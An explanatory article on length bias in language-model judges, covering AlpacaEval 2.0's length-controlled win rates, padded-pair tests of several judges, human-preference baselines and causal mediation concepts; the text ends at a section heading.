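# Length bias in language-model judges and length-controlled win rates

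## What is being compared, and how a judge scores it

Developers often score a language model by asking another language model, the judge, which of two answers to the same instruction is better. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their content merits. A length-controlled (LC) win rate corrects for this bias statistically by estimating how often a model would have won if its answers had been the same length as its opponent's. The best-known version belongs to AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark built largely at Stanford University. Many papers use AlpacaEval 2.0 scores to show how much a training method improves a model.

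### The models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, usually in two stages. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on example instructions and answers. Preference training then uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those judgments are typically used to train a separate reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers and the judgments about them.

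Suppose a model is given the instruction "Why do onions make people cry?" (this example and its answers are invented). A base model continues it as it would any other text. Web pages with one such question often have more, so the model might write "Why do cats purr? Why is the sky blue? Find the answers to these and 97 other questions inside." An instruction-tuned model might write "Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes, and tears wash it out." After preference training, the same model might give the same explanation at three times the length, with the chemistry and a list of ways to avoid the tears.

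A lightly adapted model falls between the base model and the fully tuned one. It is a base model given only a prompt with examples, or tuned on roughly a thousand examples or fewer. If the prompt has three questions with good answers before the onion question, the most likely continuation is an answer, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The unprompted base model above did not answer at all, so any sensible judge will mark it down. A lightly adapted model is harder to judge against the fully tuned one, because its answer may be just as correct and differ mainly in detail, polish and length.

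### Pairwise judging and the raw win rate

In pairwise judging, the evaluated model and a fixed baseline model both answer every instruction in a set, and the judge compares the two answers to each. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the raw win rate of a model m over a baseline b as

winrate(m, b) = 100 · E[f(z_m, z_b, x)]

where x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the two answers, f is the judge's probability that z_m is the better one, and E is the average over the instructions. Suppose the judge gives the evaluated model probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 on three instructions. The raw win rate is then 50%, although a count of outright wins would give one in three.

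A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%. Any correction should preserve both properties. The win rate compares each evaluated model only with the baseline, so when a paper reports 20% for a tuned model and 5% for its base model, neither figure gives the share of instructions on which the tuned model would beat the base model.

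### How AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval applies this procedure to 805 single-turn instructions. They come from five earlier collections (self-instruct, open-assistant, vicuna, koala and hh-rlhf), according to the project's README on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page. Most are short. The *alpaca_eval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a separate evaluation toolkit, lists a mean of 165 characters and a maximum of 1,917. The same group adapted the set from one it had made for AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on preference training. AlpacaFarm capped answers at 300 tokens (word pieces). AlpacaEval raised the cap to 2,000, so answers can differ far more in length.

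For each instruction, the software shows the judge both answers in random order, because the developers had found that judges tend to prefer whichever answer they see first. The instruction seeds the randomization, so the order can be reproduced across runs. In version 2.0, the judge replies with a single token that names the better answer. The software computes the score from the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible tokens, so a judge that puts 0.8 on the evaluated model's answer adds 0.8 of a win to that model's total. Two identical answers count as half a win each.

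The stored results record each preference as a number from 1 to 2, where 2 means that the evaluated model won. The win rate is the mean of these numbers, minus one. One line of the README wrongly describes "preference minus one" as the probability that the baseline's answer is better. The README's formula shows that it is the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better.

To check the judge against human opinion, the developers had four crowd workers compare the answers in each of about 650 pairs. Version 1's judge agreed with the majority on 69.2% of the pairs, while a single crowd worker agreed with the majority of the other three on 65.7%. The judge therefore did at least as well as one more crowd worker, on a task where people often disagree. In the README, the developers still advise against using the benchmark for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model,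 partly because the instructions are simpler than much real use and partly because judges weigh style above factual accuracy.

Version 2.0 followed in January 2024 and changed both the opponent and the judge:

| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict on each pair | win, loss or tie | probability between 0 and 1 |
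| Raw win rate of GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Raw win rate of Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The old baseline, an OpenAI model from 2022, had become too easy to beat, and the strongest models' win rates were clustering near 100%. With the new baseline, the weakest models' win rates cluster near zero instead. Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model, now wins almost no comparisons, and base models and lightly adapted ones are liable to score about as low. A score therefore means little unless the benchmark version is reported with it.

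"GPT-4 Turbo" here means the snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview. tatsu-lab's *Releases* page, the project's change log, lists a bug fix that returned the software to that snapshot. The same model therefore wrote one of the two answers in every pair it judges. The developers acknowledge that judges tend to prefer answers like their own, but considered this a smaller problem than length. On a subset of models, they got the same ranking with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges.

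In version 1's short leaderboard, a gap of one or two percentage points between models may also be due to chance, because the standard errors are as high as 1.7 points.

### Log odds

Percentages measure effects poorly near 0 and 100, so the regression behind the LC win rate adds up its effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of winning. Log odds are zero when p = 0.5 and negative when p is lower.

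Raw win rates from Dubois and colleagues show how percentages convert to log odds. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9.2%, and ln(0.092/0.908) is −2.29. Alpaca 7B scored 2.6%, and ln(0.026/0.974) is −3.62. The two models are 6.6 percentage points apart, or 1.33 in log odds. The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 scored 22.1%, which is 27.9 points below the baseline's 50%, or 1.26 in log odds. The 6.6-point gap is therefore slightly larger in log odds than the 27.9-point gap.

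The share of an advantage that remains after a correction can differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or log odds. A win rate converted to log odds is a convenient summary, but it is not a coefficient from the regression, because a win rate is an average over 805 instructions and the log odds of an average are not the average of the log odds.

### The benchmark in 2026

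The leaderboard appears not to have been updated since the end of 2024. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's page describing the position in October 2026, dates the last leaderboard update to 27 December 2024 and calls the benchmark stale. The tracker Ecosyste.ms, which checked the code repository in March 2025, recorded its last change on the same day. The last major update listed in the project's README is from 12 March 2024, when length-controlled scores became the default. In December 2024, the *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* page on the tracker RepositoryStats listed version 0.6.5, from August 2024, as the latest release. Klu also reports that the toolkit gained a GPT-4.1 judge option in August 2025. The tracker Beam's undated *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* page lists the last commit as a year old and also labels the project stale.

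The loss of the judge matters more than the missing updates. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates for the judge, gpt-4-1106-preview: 26 March 2026 and 23 October 2026. Both have passed, so nobody can now use OpenAI's public service to score a new model by the official procedure. The project stores the baseline's 805 answers, and the judge's verdicts on the models already listed are still available for anyone to reanalyze. A new model needs a different judge, so its score will not be comparable with the published ones.

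Papers from the first weeks of 2026 still follow the original pattern. *SP^2DPO* (2026) and *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which propose variants of DPO, report both a raw and an LC win rate. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports both, with gpt-4-1106-preview as the judge and the baseline.

By September, "AlpacaEval 2" could refer to a different setup. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) kept the 805 instructions and the GPT-4 Turbo baseline but used one Gemini and three Claude models as judges, asked them for a plain verdict of A, B or tie, and reported only raw win rates. It aimed to measure how often a judge contradicts itself when given identical input ten times. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flip rate per comparison on AlpacaEval was 5.3%, yet no model moved from beating the baseline to losing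 to it. Length control was irrelevant to that measurement because it adjusts the average and leaves each verdict unchanged. It does matter when comparing models of different verbosity, and the EvalScope toolkit also offers AlpacaEval without it. Readers of an "AlpacaEval 2" score from 2026 therefore need to check which judge produced it and whether it is raw or length-controlled.

### Why length gets in the way

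Models differ widely in how much they write. In the leaderboard data of Dubois and colleagues, the baseline's answers average 2,049 characters, while the June 2023 GPT-4's average 1,140. These differences affect the judge's scores. When the researchers told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%.

Tuning may teach a model to answer the question, to get facts right and to write longer answers than necessary, and a raw win rate combines these effects in one number. Statisticians call length a mediator here, a variable through which a cause acts, because tuning changes the length of answers and length sways the judge. If the tuned answers are longer, a judge that favors length overstates what tuning added. It can also understate the gain, because a base model that fails to stop may write more than its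 tuned version. The raw win rate therefore can't show how much of a tuned model's measured advantage remains at equal length, which has to be determined for each comparison.

The answer bears on a wider dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mainly teaches the model which formats to use when it responds to people.

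*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for and against the hypothesis. In its favor, Zhou's group turned a base model into a strong instruction follower with 1,000 examples, and Lin and colleagues (2024) got a base model to follow instructions using only a carefully designed prompt. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) reply that on many tasks performance levels off only after a lot of further training, which would be odd if the base model already had the ability.

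Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", which is part of the trouble. They propose to measure the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model to perform strongly on some tasks. But getting the most out of a model that had only been through pre-training typically took megabytes to gigabytes, so an ability can be present in the base model and still take a long program to reach. Later training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude.

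This dispute relies on win rates because open-ended instructions have no answer key. A prompted base model that scores close to a fully tuned one supports the hypothesis, and a wide gap counts against it. But if the judge favors length, the gap may be wide only because the tuned model writes more, or narrow only because the prompted model does.

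## Testing whether a judge favors longer answers

Whether a long answer wins because of its length depends on the judge, and anyone who can query the judge can test this by changing an answer's length and leaving everything else alone. Counting how often the longer answer wins in ordinary data is not enough, because longer answers often contain more information, and an unbiased judge may prefer them for that reason. They also differ from short answers in other ways, such as using more lists or technical terms, and a simple correlation can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of length.

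### How the test works

The usual method is to have a language model pad an existing answer. The short answer to the onion question was "Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes, and tears wash it out." A padded version (also invented) might be "When a person cuts into an onion, the cutting releases a gas, and this gas is one that irritates the eyes. Because the gas irritates the eyes, the eyes produce tears, and these tears then wash the gas out of the eyes." The padded version is nearly three times as long but contains the same facts, so a judge that favors it is rewarding length.

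Rewriting an answer to change its length can also change its tone or word choice. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, deal with this by rewriting twice. A model first lengthens the original answer, then shortens the long version. The judge compares only the two rewrites, so both answers carry traces of the rewriting model.

It is hard to lengthen an answer without adding content. In one example, the short answer is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A judge could reasonably prefer the longer answer for that extra content, so somebody has to read a sample of the answer pairs before trusting the result.

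The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If it picks whichever answer comes first, the two verdicts cancel out. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, turns the verdicts into a signed bias score:

b = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter)

The score b runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. If a judge prefers the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, prefers the shorter one in 10 and declares 10 ties, b is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. For a judge that outputs a probability p for the longer answer, as AlpacaEval's does, each pair contributes 2p − 1.

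With n pairs, the 95% margin of error is at most about ±1.96/√n, and smaller if there are many ties. That bound is ±0.28 for 50 pairs and ±0.10 for 400. A pair shown in both orders still counts as one pair.

A score near zero can mean that the judge ignores padding, but a judge that guesses at random will also score near zero. Control pairs distinguish the two cases. The experimenter cuts the end off a thorough answer and pairs the shortened version with the original, so that the longer answer is more complete. A judge that guesses will get about half of the controls right, and one that always prefers short answers will get them all wrong. A judge that always prefers long answers will get them all right, so good results on the controls mean little without results on the padded pairs.

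### The "repetitive list" test

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is their set of 80 two-turn questions for chat assistants. They took 23 model answers to these questions that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list before the original one, so an answer with five items became one with ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

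Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All the judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

A difference that large is not due to chance, even with only 23 answers. But repeating a list is a crude form of padding and probably easier to detect than general wordiness. The failure rate also leaves out how often a judge preferred the shorter answer, so GPT-4's 8.7% could reflect either no length bias or a bias against longer answers. GPT-4's good result also may not apply to its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, which favored the baseline model's more detailed answers in the test by Dubois and colleagues, although some of that preference may have been justified because the detail was useful.

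### Five judges on padded pairs

Soumik applied the signed score to five judges between April and June 2025, using 50 questions that covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each, averaging 64 words, and a longer one, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add no new facts. For 25 control pairs, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length.

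The table gives the padded-pair scores under three prompts. The plain prompt asks for a verdict with a reason. The second requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The third adds a rubric with five criteria, including completeness, and runs each pair in both orders. The last column is a similar score for formatting, where a positive number means the judge preferred markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) to plain prose with the same content.

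| Judge | Length, plain prompt | Length, step-by-step | Length, step-by-step and rubric | Markdown, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

With the plain prompt, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favor longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably does. GPT-4o's score comes from a difference of two pairs and Claude's from a difference of six, so neither is good evidence of a preference for short answers. In the list of main claims, Soumik describes the bias as negative in all five models, which contradicts these results. On the control pairs, the judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they were not guessing.

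These results agree fairly well with those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who reported a 60.1% preference for lengthened answers among the reward models and judges they tested. That corresponds to a signed score of about +0.2 if there were no ties.

In 16 of the 50 pairs in Soumik's experiment, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. An earlier version of the analysis had confused an answer's slot with its length, which distorted the scores, and Soumik corrected this by counting the tokens in each answer. With the plain prompt, the judges saw each pair in only one order, with the longer answer first in 34 pairs. This probably had little effect on the results, since none of the five judges had a position bias above 0.04 on identical answers.

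The other is formatting, which swayed every judge except Llama 3.3 more than padding did. If the rewriting model turns a paragraph into a bulleted list while lengthening it, the test will mostly measure the effect of the bullets. Both answers in a pair should therefore have the same formatting.

### Why a larger study found almost no bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, appear to have found the opposite. They tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. Llama 3.3 scored 0.0011 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.0025. They recommend that people who validate judges under standard pairwise prompts stop emphasizing verbosity bias.

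Norman and colleagues instead computed the Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, using 2,391 existing pairs of MT-Bench answers that nobody had deliberately padded. One answer in a natural pair is often better, and then the judge will choose it whatever the lengths. In a padded pair the content is equal, so even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. Natural answers also contain both useful detail and padding, so a judge that rewards detail and penalizes padding could have a correlation near zero while reacting strongly to each.

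This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Humans judged 24% of the 400 MT-Bench pairs in Soumik's sample to be ties. If Llama 3.3 favored the longer answer by 0.44 in those pairs and length had no effect in the rest, the longer answer would win about 11 percentage points more often than the shorter one (0.24 × 0.44), and the correlation would be roughly 0.1. The published correlation is about 0.001.

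The other pairs may contain offsetting effects. Correlations this close to zero would also arise if an analysis pooled both orders of each pair and reversed the verdicts but not the length differences, because the two halves would cancel. Anyone computing this correlation should check for that mistake.

The prompts differed too. Norman and colleagues used a single template and suppressed the judges' reasoning wherever they could, while Soumik's plain prompt asked for a reason. Norman and colleagues caution that their result doesn't prove verbosity bias is solved.

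Padded pairs are probably the better guide for comparing base and tuned models in the cases that matter most, where a good lightly adapted model's answer differs from the fully tuned model's mainly in length. Those comparisons are much like padded pairs.

### Judges that reason first

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing out a chain of reasoning before the verdict makes a judge less susceptible to padding. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model that can run with or without its reasoning mode. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, in which the better answer was already known, and had another model make the worse one more verbose.

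The judge's consistency score was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. The gain was larger on a set of difficult chat questions (from 59.5% to 71.9%) than on reasoning tasks (from 88.3% to 95.1%).

This is evidence that reasoning helps a small judge stay with the better answer, but it is weaker evidence about length bias. Reasoning made the same judge steadier in every bias test, including one where the researchers only swapped the order of the answers (from 83.4% to 91.3%). Much of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with length. Jayarao and colleagues also padded only the worse answers, so a judge that dislikes all long answers would have done well too.

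In Soumik's results, asking for step-by-step analysis moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26 and did not lower any judge's score. The two findings are compatible, because reasoning can uncover an error when one answer is wrong, but there is no error to find when both answers have the same content. A judge that works through them point by point may then credit the longer one with being more thorough. Soumik suggests a similar explanation. The test is still necessary when reasoning is switched on.

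### Newer judges punish padding

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better answers as well as the worse ones. They took their material from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases that has 500 mathematics and science questions for this test. Each question has two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They ran seven language-model judges in October 2026, including five current ones: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

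The researchers sent every original pair to the judge twice to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, then subtracted that rate from the rate of change after padding. They counted a judge as biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was above 5 percentage points.

All five current judges met that standard when the better answer was the padded one. They are biased against padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo is biased toward it. A test that pads only the better or only the worse answer can miss a bias completely. The original CALM test pads only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding looks accurate because its bias favors the correct answer.

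The current judges penalized padding even though the prompt instructed every judge to ignore length. This was not clearly a mistake, because padding can make an answer worse to read and people also have preferences about length.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return only a probability for each answer. Across most of the bias tests, 30% of these models' verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. If ordinary judges behave the same way, this supports the idea that length matters mainly when two answers are close.

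Reward models have similarly shifted from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. This measure can be applied to any set of pairs where the right answer is known, including the solutions to grade-school math problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026). There, an older reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, a difference of +34 points. For four newer reward models, the difference was between −8 and −25 points.

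### Which judges need correcting

A judge needs correcting if its score is clearly above or below zero when tested with the evaluation's prompt. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro need correcting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably does. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Ayyagari's main judge, so the raw win rates in that study are a poor way to compare a wordy model with a terse one.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 seem to need little length correction with a plain prompt. With step-by-step analysis and a rubric, GPT-4o does need correction, and Claude may. The five judges from 2026 may need correction in the opposite direction, because their raw win rates could understate the quality of a tuned model that pads its answers.

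You can't predict a judge's length bias from the company that made it. Claude-v1 nearly always failed the repeated-list test, Claude Sonnet 4 was roughly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives padded answers lower scores. A test result therefore applies only to the model version and prompt tested, and changing either calls for a new test.

Testing a judge on 400 padded pairs and 100 controls, each shown in both orders, takes 1,000 judgments. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, that costs between $0.31 and $7.28, depending on which of the five current judges is tested.

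## Deciding when a preference for length is an error

Padded pairs show how a judge reacts to length when the content is equal. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer often has more content too, so a judge that picks it 68% of the time could be favoring length, correctly choosing the better answer, or doing some of each. Distinguishing these requires knowing how often the longer answer is better, which researchers usually estimate by asking people.

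### People as the yardstick

AlpacaEval's developers compared GPT-4, the judge in version 1, with their crowd workers. When two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, the workers preferred the longer one 64% of the time and GPT-4 did 68% of the time, according to the README on PyPI. Other judges ranged from 59% (ChatGPT) to 79% (Llama 3 70B). With about 650 pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly two points, so the four-point gap between GPT-4 and the workers is weak evidence that GPT-4 overvalues length.

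The developers also scored a rule that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the workers' majority on 62.2% of the pairs, 3.5 points less than a single worker did. The developers suspect that this agreement reflects how they collected the data, using 16 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, more than a true human preference for length. The rule was poor at ranking models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4's, though the comparison covered only nine models.

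People favor longer answers elsewhere too. Among users of Scale AI's chat application, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Some of this preference is probably for content. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) fitted a regression to human choices between long-form answers and found that coherence and completeness were the strongest positive predictors.

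Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, used human choices to measure a judge's bias. They took pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which a person has marked the more helpful of two assistants, and asked GPT-4 to choose as well. GPT-4 usually agreed when the person had chosen the longer conversation and often disagreed when the person had chosen the shorter one. Their bias score is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

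bias = P(judge disagrees | person chose shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose longer)

The score was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had done well on the repeated-list test of Zheng and colleagues, so passing that test doesn't guarantee that a judge will treat length as people do. Newer judges have the same bias, but it is weaker. In the test by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o contradicted the human choice 419 times and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 248 of 432 contradictions, and Llama 4 Scout in 232 of 431.

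Human error can produce this pattern even when the judge is perfect. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and that each human label is right 70% of the time (both numbers are invented). People then choose the longer answer in 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), because random mistakes pull their rate toward 50%. A perfect judge chooses it in 60%, so it appears to overvalue length by six points. Its bias score is +0.17, about half of GPT-4's. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so some of GPT-4's score may come from mistakes in the labels. Anyone comparing a judge with people should collect several votes on each pair and use the majority.

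### Why a shared preference can still be exploited

AlpacaEval's original developers did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers because their crowd workers had a similar preference. Dubois and colleagues report that the lack of a correction became a problem once the benchmark was a public leaderboard, because model builders could exploit the judge's preference more than human readers would probably have tolerated.

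Length can help predict quality as long as writers lengthen their answers mainly to add content. Rewarding builders for length gives them a reason to add words without content, and the more they do this, the less length helps predict quality. The agreement between judge and workers was measured on answers written before anyone was trying to raise an AlpacaEval score, so it doesn't show how the judge would treat answers written to raise that score.

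Human voters can be exploited too. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) found that length affected their votes more than any formatting feature it measured. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena, which runs the site, then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which Llama 4's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). A judge that matched these voters exactly could have been exploited in the same way.

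### How a correlation misleads

Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but human judgment is still needed to decide whether a preference for length is an error. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made this comparison for judges of medical answers. In one dataset, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in rank, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. The gain may reflect bias, or the longer answers may have covered more of what the question required.

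Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out the difference formally for reward models, and their argument also applies to judges that compare pairs. If R is the score, the simple comparison is

E[R | answer is long] − E[R | answer is short]

whereas the causal effect of length is

E[R(long version) − R(short version)]

where the two versions of each answer differ in nothing but length. The simple comparison can be large even when length itself has no effect on the score. The effect of shortening long answers can also differ from the effect of lengthening short ones, so it is worth testing both.

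*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how much two interpretations of the same data can differ. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers against a rubric, which included the official answer for most questions.

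Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters against 230) and scored almost the same on average (0.875 against 0.868). Luna's average score ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 across effort levels, while the length of its answers hardly changed. At high effort, Luna's 234-character answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's 538-character answers.

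Lin's explanation is that an answer covering more of the rubric is both longer and better, so length indicates completeness among answers to the same question. It doesn't indicate completeness when comparing the two models, because one of them uses more words anyway. The two results can both be true because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. Sonnet's longer answers could have scored slightly higher on most questions and much lower on a few.

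The equal averages don't rule out a length bias either, because no human marked the answers. Sonnet's answers could have been somewhat worse in content, with the judges making up the difference by rewarding length. The judges also saw official answers, which AlpacaEval's judge does not. When Lin removed both the official answers and the grading criteria, a measure of agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074. A judge without an official answer may therefore treat length differently. Changing the length of an answer while keeping its content, as in the padded-pair tests, gives much stronger evidence than either comparison.

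### Total effect and controlled direct effect

Even a perfect measurement of a judge's length bias would not settle how to compare a base model with its tuned version, because tuning changes both what the answers contain and how long they are. Content and length each affect the verdict, so both mediate the effect of tuning, and the correction targets length. Content also affects length, since it takes more words to say more.

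Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the quantities needed here. Let Y be the judge's probability that a model's answer beats the baseline's. The total effect of tuning is

E[Y(tuned)] − E[Y(base)]

with each model writing as much as it normally does. It answers the question "How much does tuning change the verdicts?" The controlled direct effect fixes the length of both models' answers at some value ℓ:

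E[Y(tuned, ℓ)] − E[Y(base, ℓ)]

The controlled direct effect is how much tuning would change the verdicts if it could not change the length. A difference in length-controlled (LC) win rates is an attempt to estimate this effect, whereas a difference in raw win rates estimates the total effect of tuning.

Suppose a tuned model has a raw win rate of 40% and its base model 10%, and that at equal length they would score 32% and 14% (again invented). The total effect is 30 points and the controlled direct effect is 18, so 60% of the gap remains on the percentage scale. The other 12 points are not necessarily the effect of length, because the controlled direct effect can vary with the length chosen. Extra length might help the tuned model more than the base model, for example, so the gap could be wider at 500 words than at 50. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes natural direct and indirect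 effects, which do add up to the total. The natural direct effect would be measured with each tuned answer at the length of the base model's answer to the same instruction.

Controlling for a mediator is an error when the goal is to estimate the total effect. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error can also enlarge or reverse an effect, although many researchers expect it to shrink one. In the paper's simulation, more education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points, because education also reduced smoking and the adjustment removed this benefit.

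The same reasoning predicts what length control should do to a tuned model's lead, assuming that tuning also improved the answers in other ways:

| | Judge favors longer answers | Judge favors shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned answers are longer | lead shrinks | lead grows |
| Tuned answers are shorter | lead grows | lead shrinks |

A base model that fails to stop belongs in the bottom row, and the judges from 2026 that penalize padding may belong in the right-hand column. A lead that grows after length control therefore doesn't show that the correction has failed. These predictions apply to win rates in percentage points. Smit and colleagues point out that on the log-odds scale, adjusting for a variable can change an effect for purely mathematical reasons.

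Estimating a controlled direct effect is straightforward in an experiment that randomizes both the treatment and the mediator. AlpacaEval doesn't randomize length, so the estimate relies on the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both length and the verdict. But content affects both. Li and colleagues give the example of a worked explanation in a reasoning problem, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. A regression that includes length but no measure of content can therefore attribute wins to length when they were due to content.

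### Padding, a missing step and thoroughness

The right quantity depends on why the tuned model's answers are longer. If tuning only taught the model to pad, as in the long version of the onion answer, the extra words add nothing for the reader, but a judge that favors length will still reward them. Holding length fixed removes that reward, so the controlled direct effect is the better measure. It is less suitable if the judge penalizes padding and readers dislike it too, because length control would then remove a deserved penalty.

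By contrast, suppose the base model explains how to bake bread but leaves out that the dough has to rise, and the tuned model includes that step. The judge is right to prefer the tuned answer, even though it is a sentence longer. In principle, the tuned model should keep this advantage at equal length, since it could include the step and cut a sentence elsewhere. But the regression doesn't measure whether an answer includes the step. If the tuned model tends to win on the instructions where its answers are longer, the correction may remove some of the credit for including needed information.

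The hardest case is a tuned model that has learned to be thorough. When asked about onions, it explains the chemistry and adds that chilling the onion first may help. The short answer contained no errors, but many readers would be glad of the extra detail. The added length comes from a skill the model learned in tuning, so holding length fixed removes part of that skill from the comparison. Dubois and colleagues list the assumption that one wants to compare models at equal length among their method's limitations. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Hu and colleagues try to split the win rate into a component independent of length and one that reflects the amount of information.

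When a judge that favors length scores a thorough model, the raw gap overstates the benefit to readers because it includes the judge's bias, and the length-controlled gap understates it because it leaves out credit for detail that readers value. If the correction is otherwise accurate, the benefit lies between the two, so someone choosing a model to deploy should look at both figures. Someone testing the superficial alignment hypothesis has more reason to hold length fixed, since writing fuller answers may be the kind of change in format that the hypothesis attributes to tuning.

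Most tuned models probably add both padding and useful detail, and win rates alone can't show how much of each. One way to find out is to have an editor cut a sample of the tuned answers to the length of the base model's, keeping as much content as possible, and then ask several people to compare each edited answer with the original. If they like the edited answers at least as much, the extra length was mostly padding. If they prefer the originals, length control is probably removing something readers want.

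## Computing a length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's correction fits a regression to the judge's existing verdicts to model how they vary with length, then predicts what the verdicts would be if the answers were equally long. It requires no changes to the answers and no new calls to the judge, so it also works on stored verdicts.

### The regression

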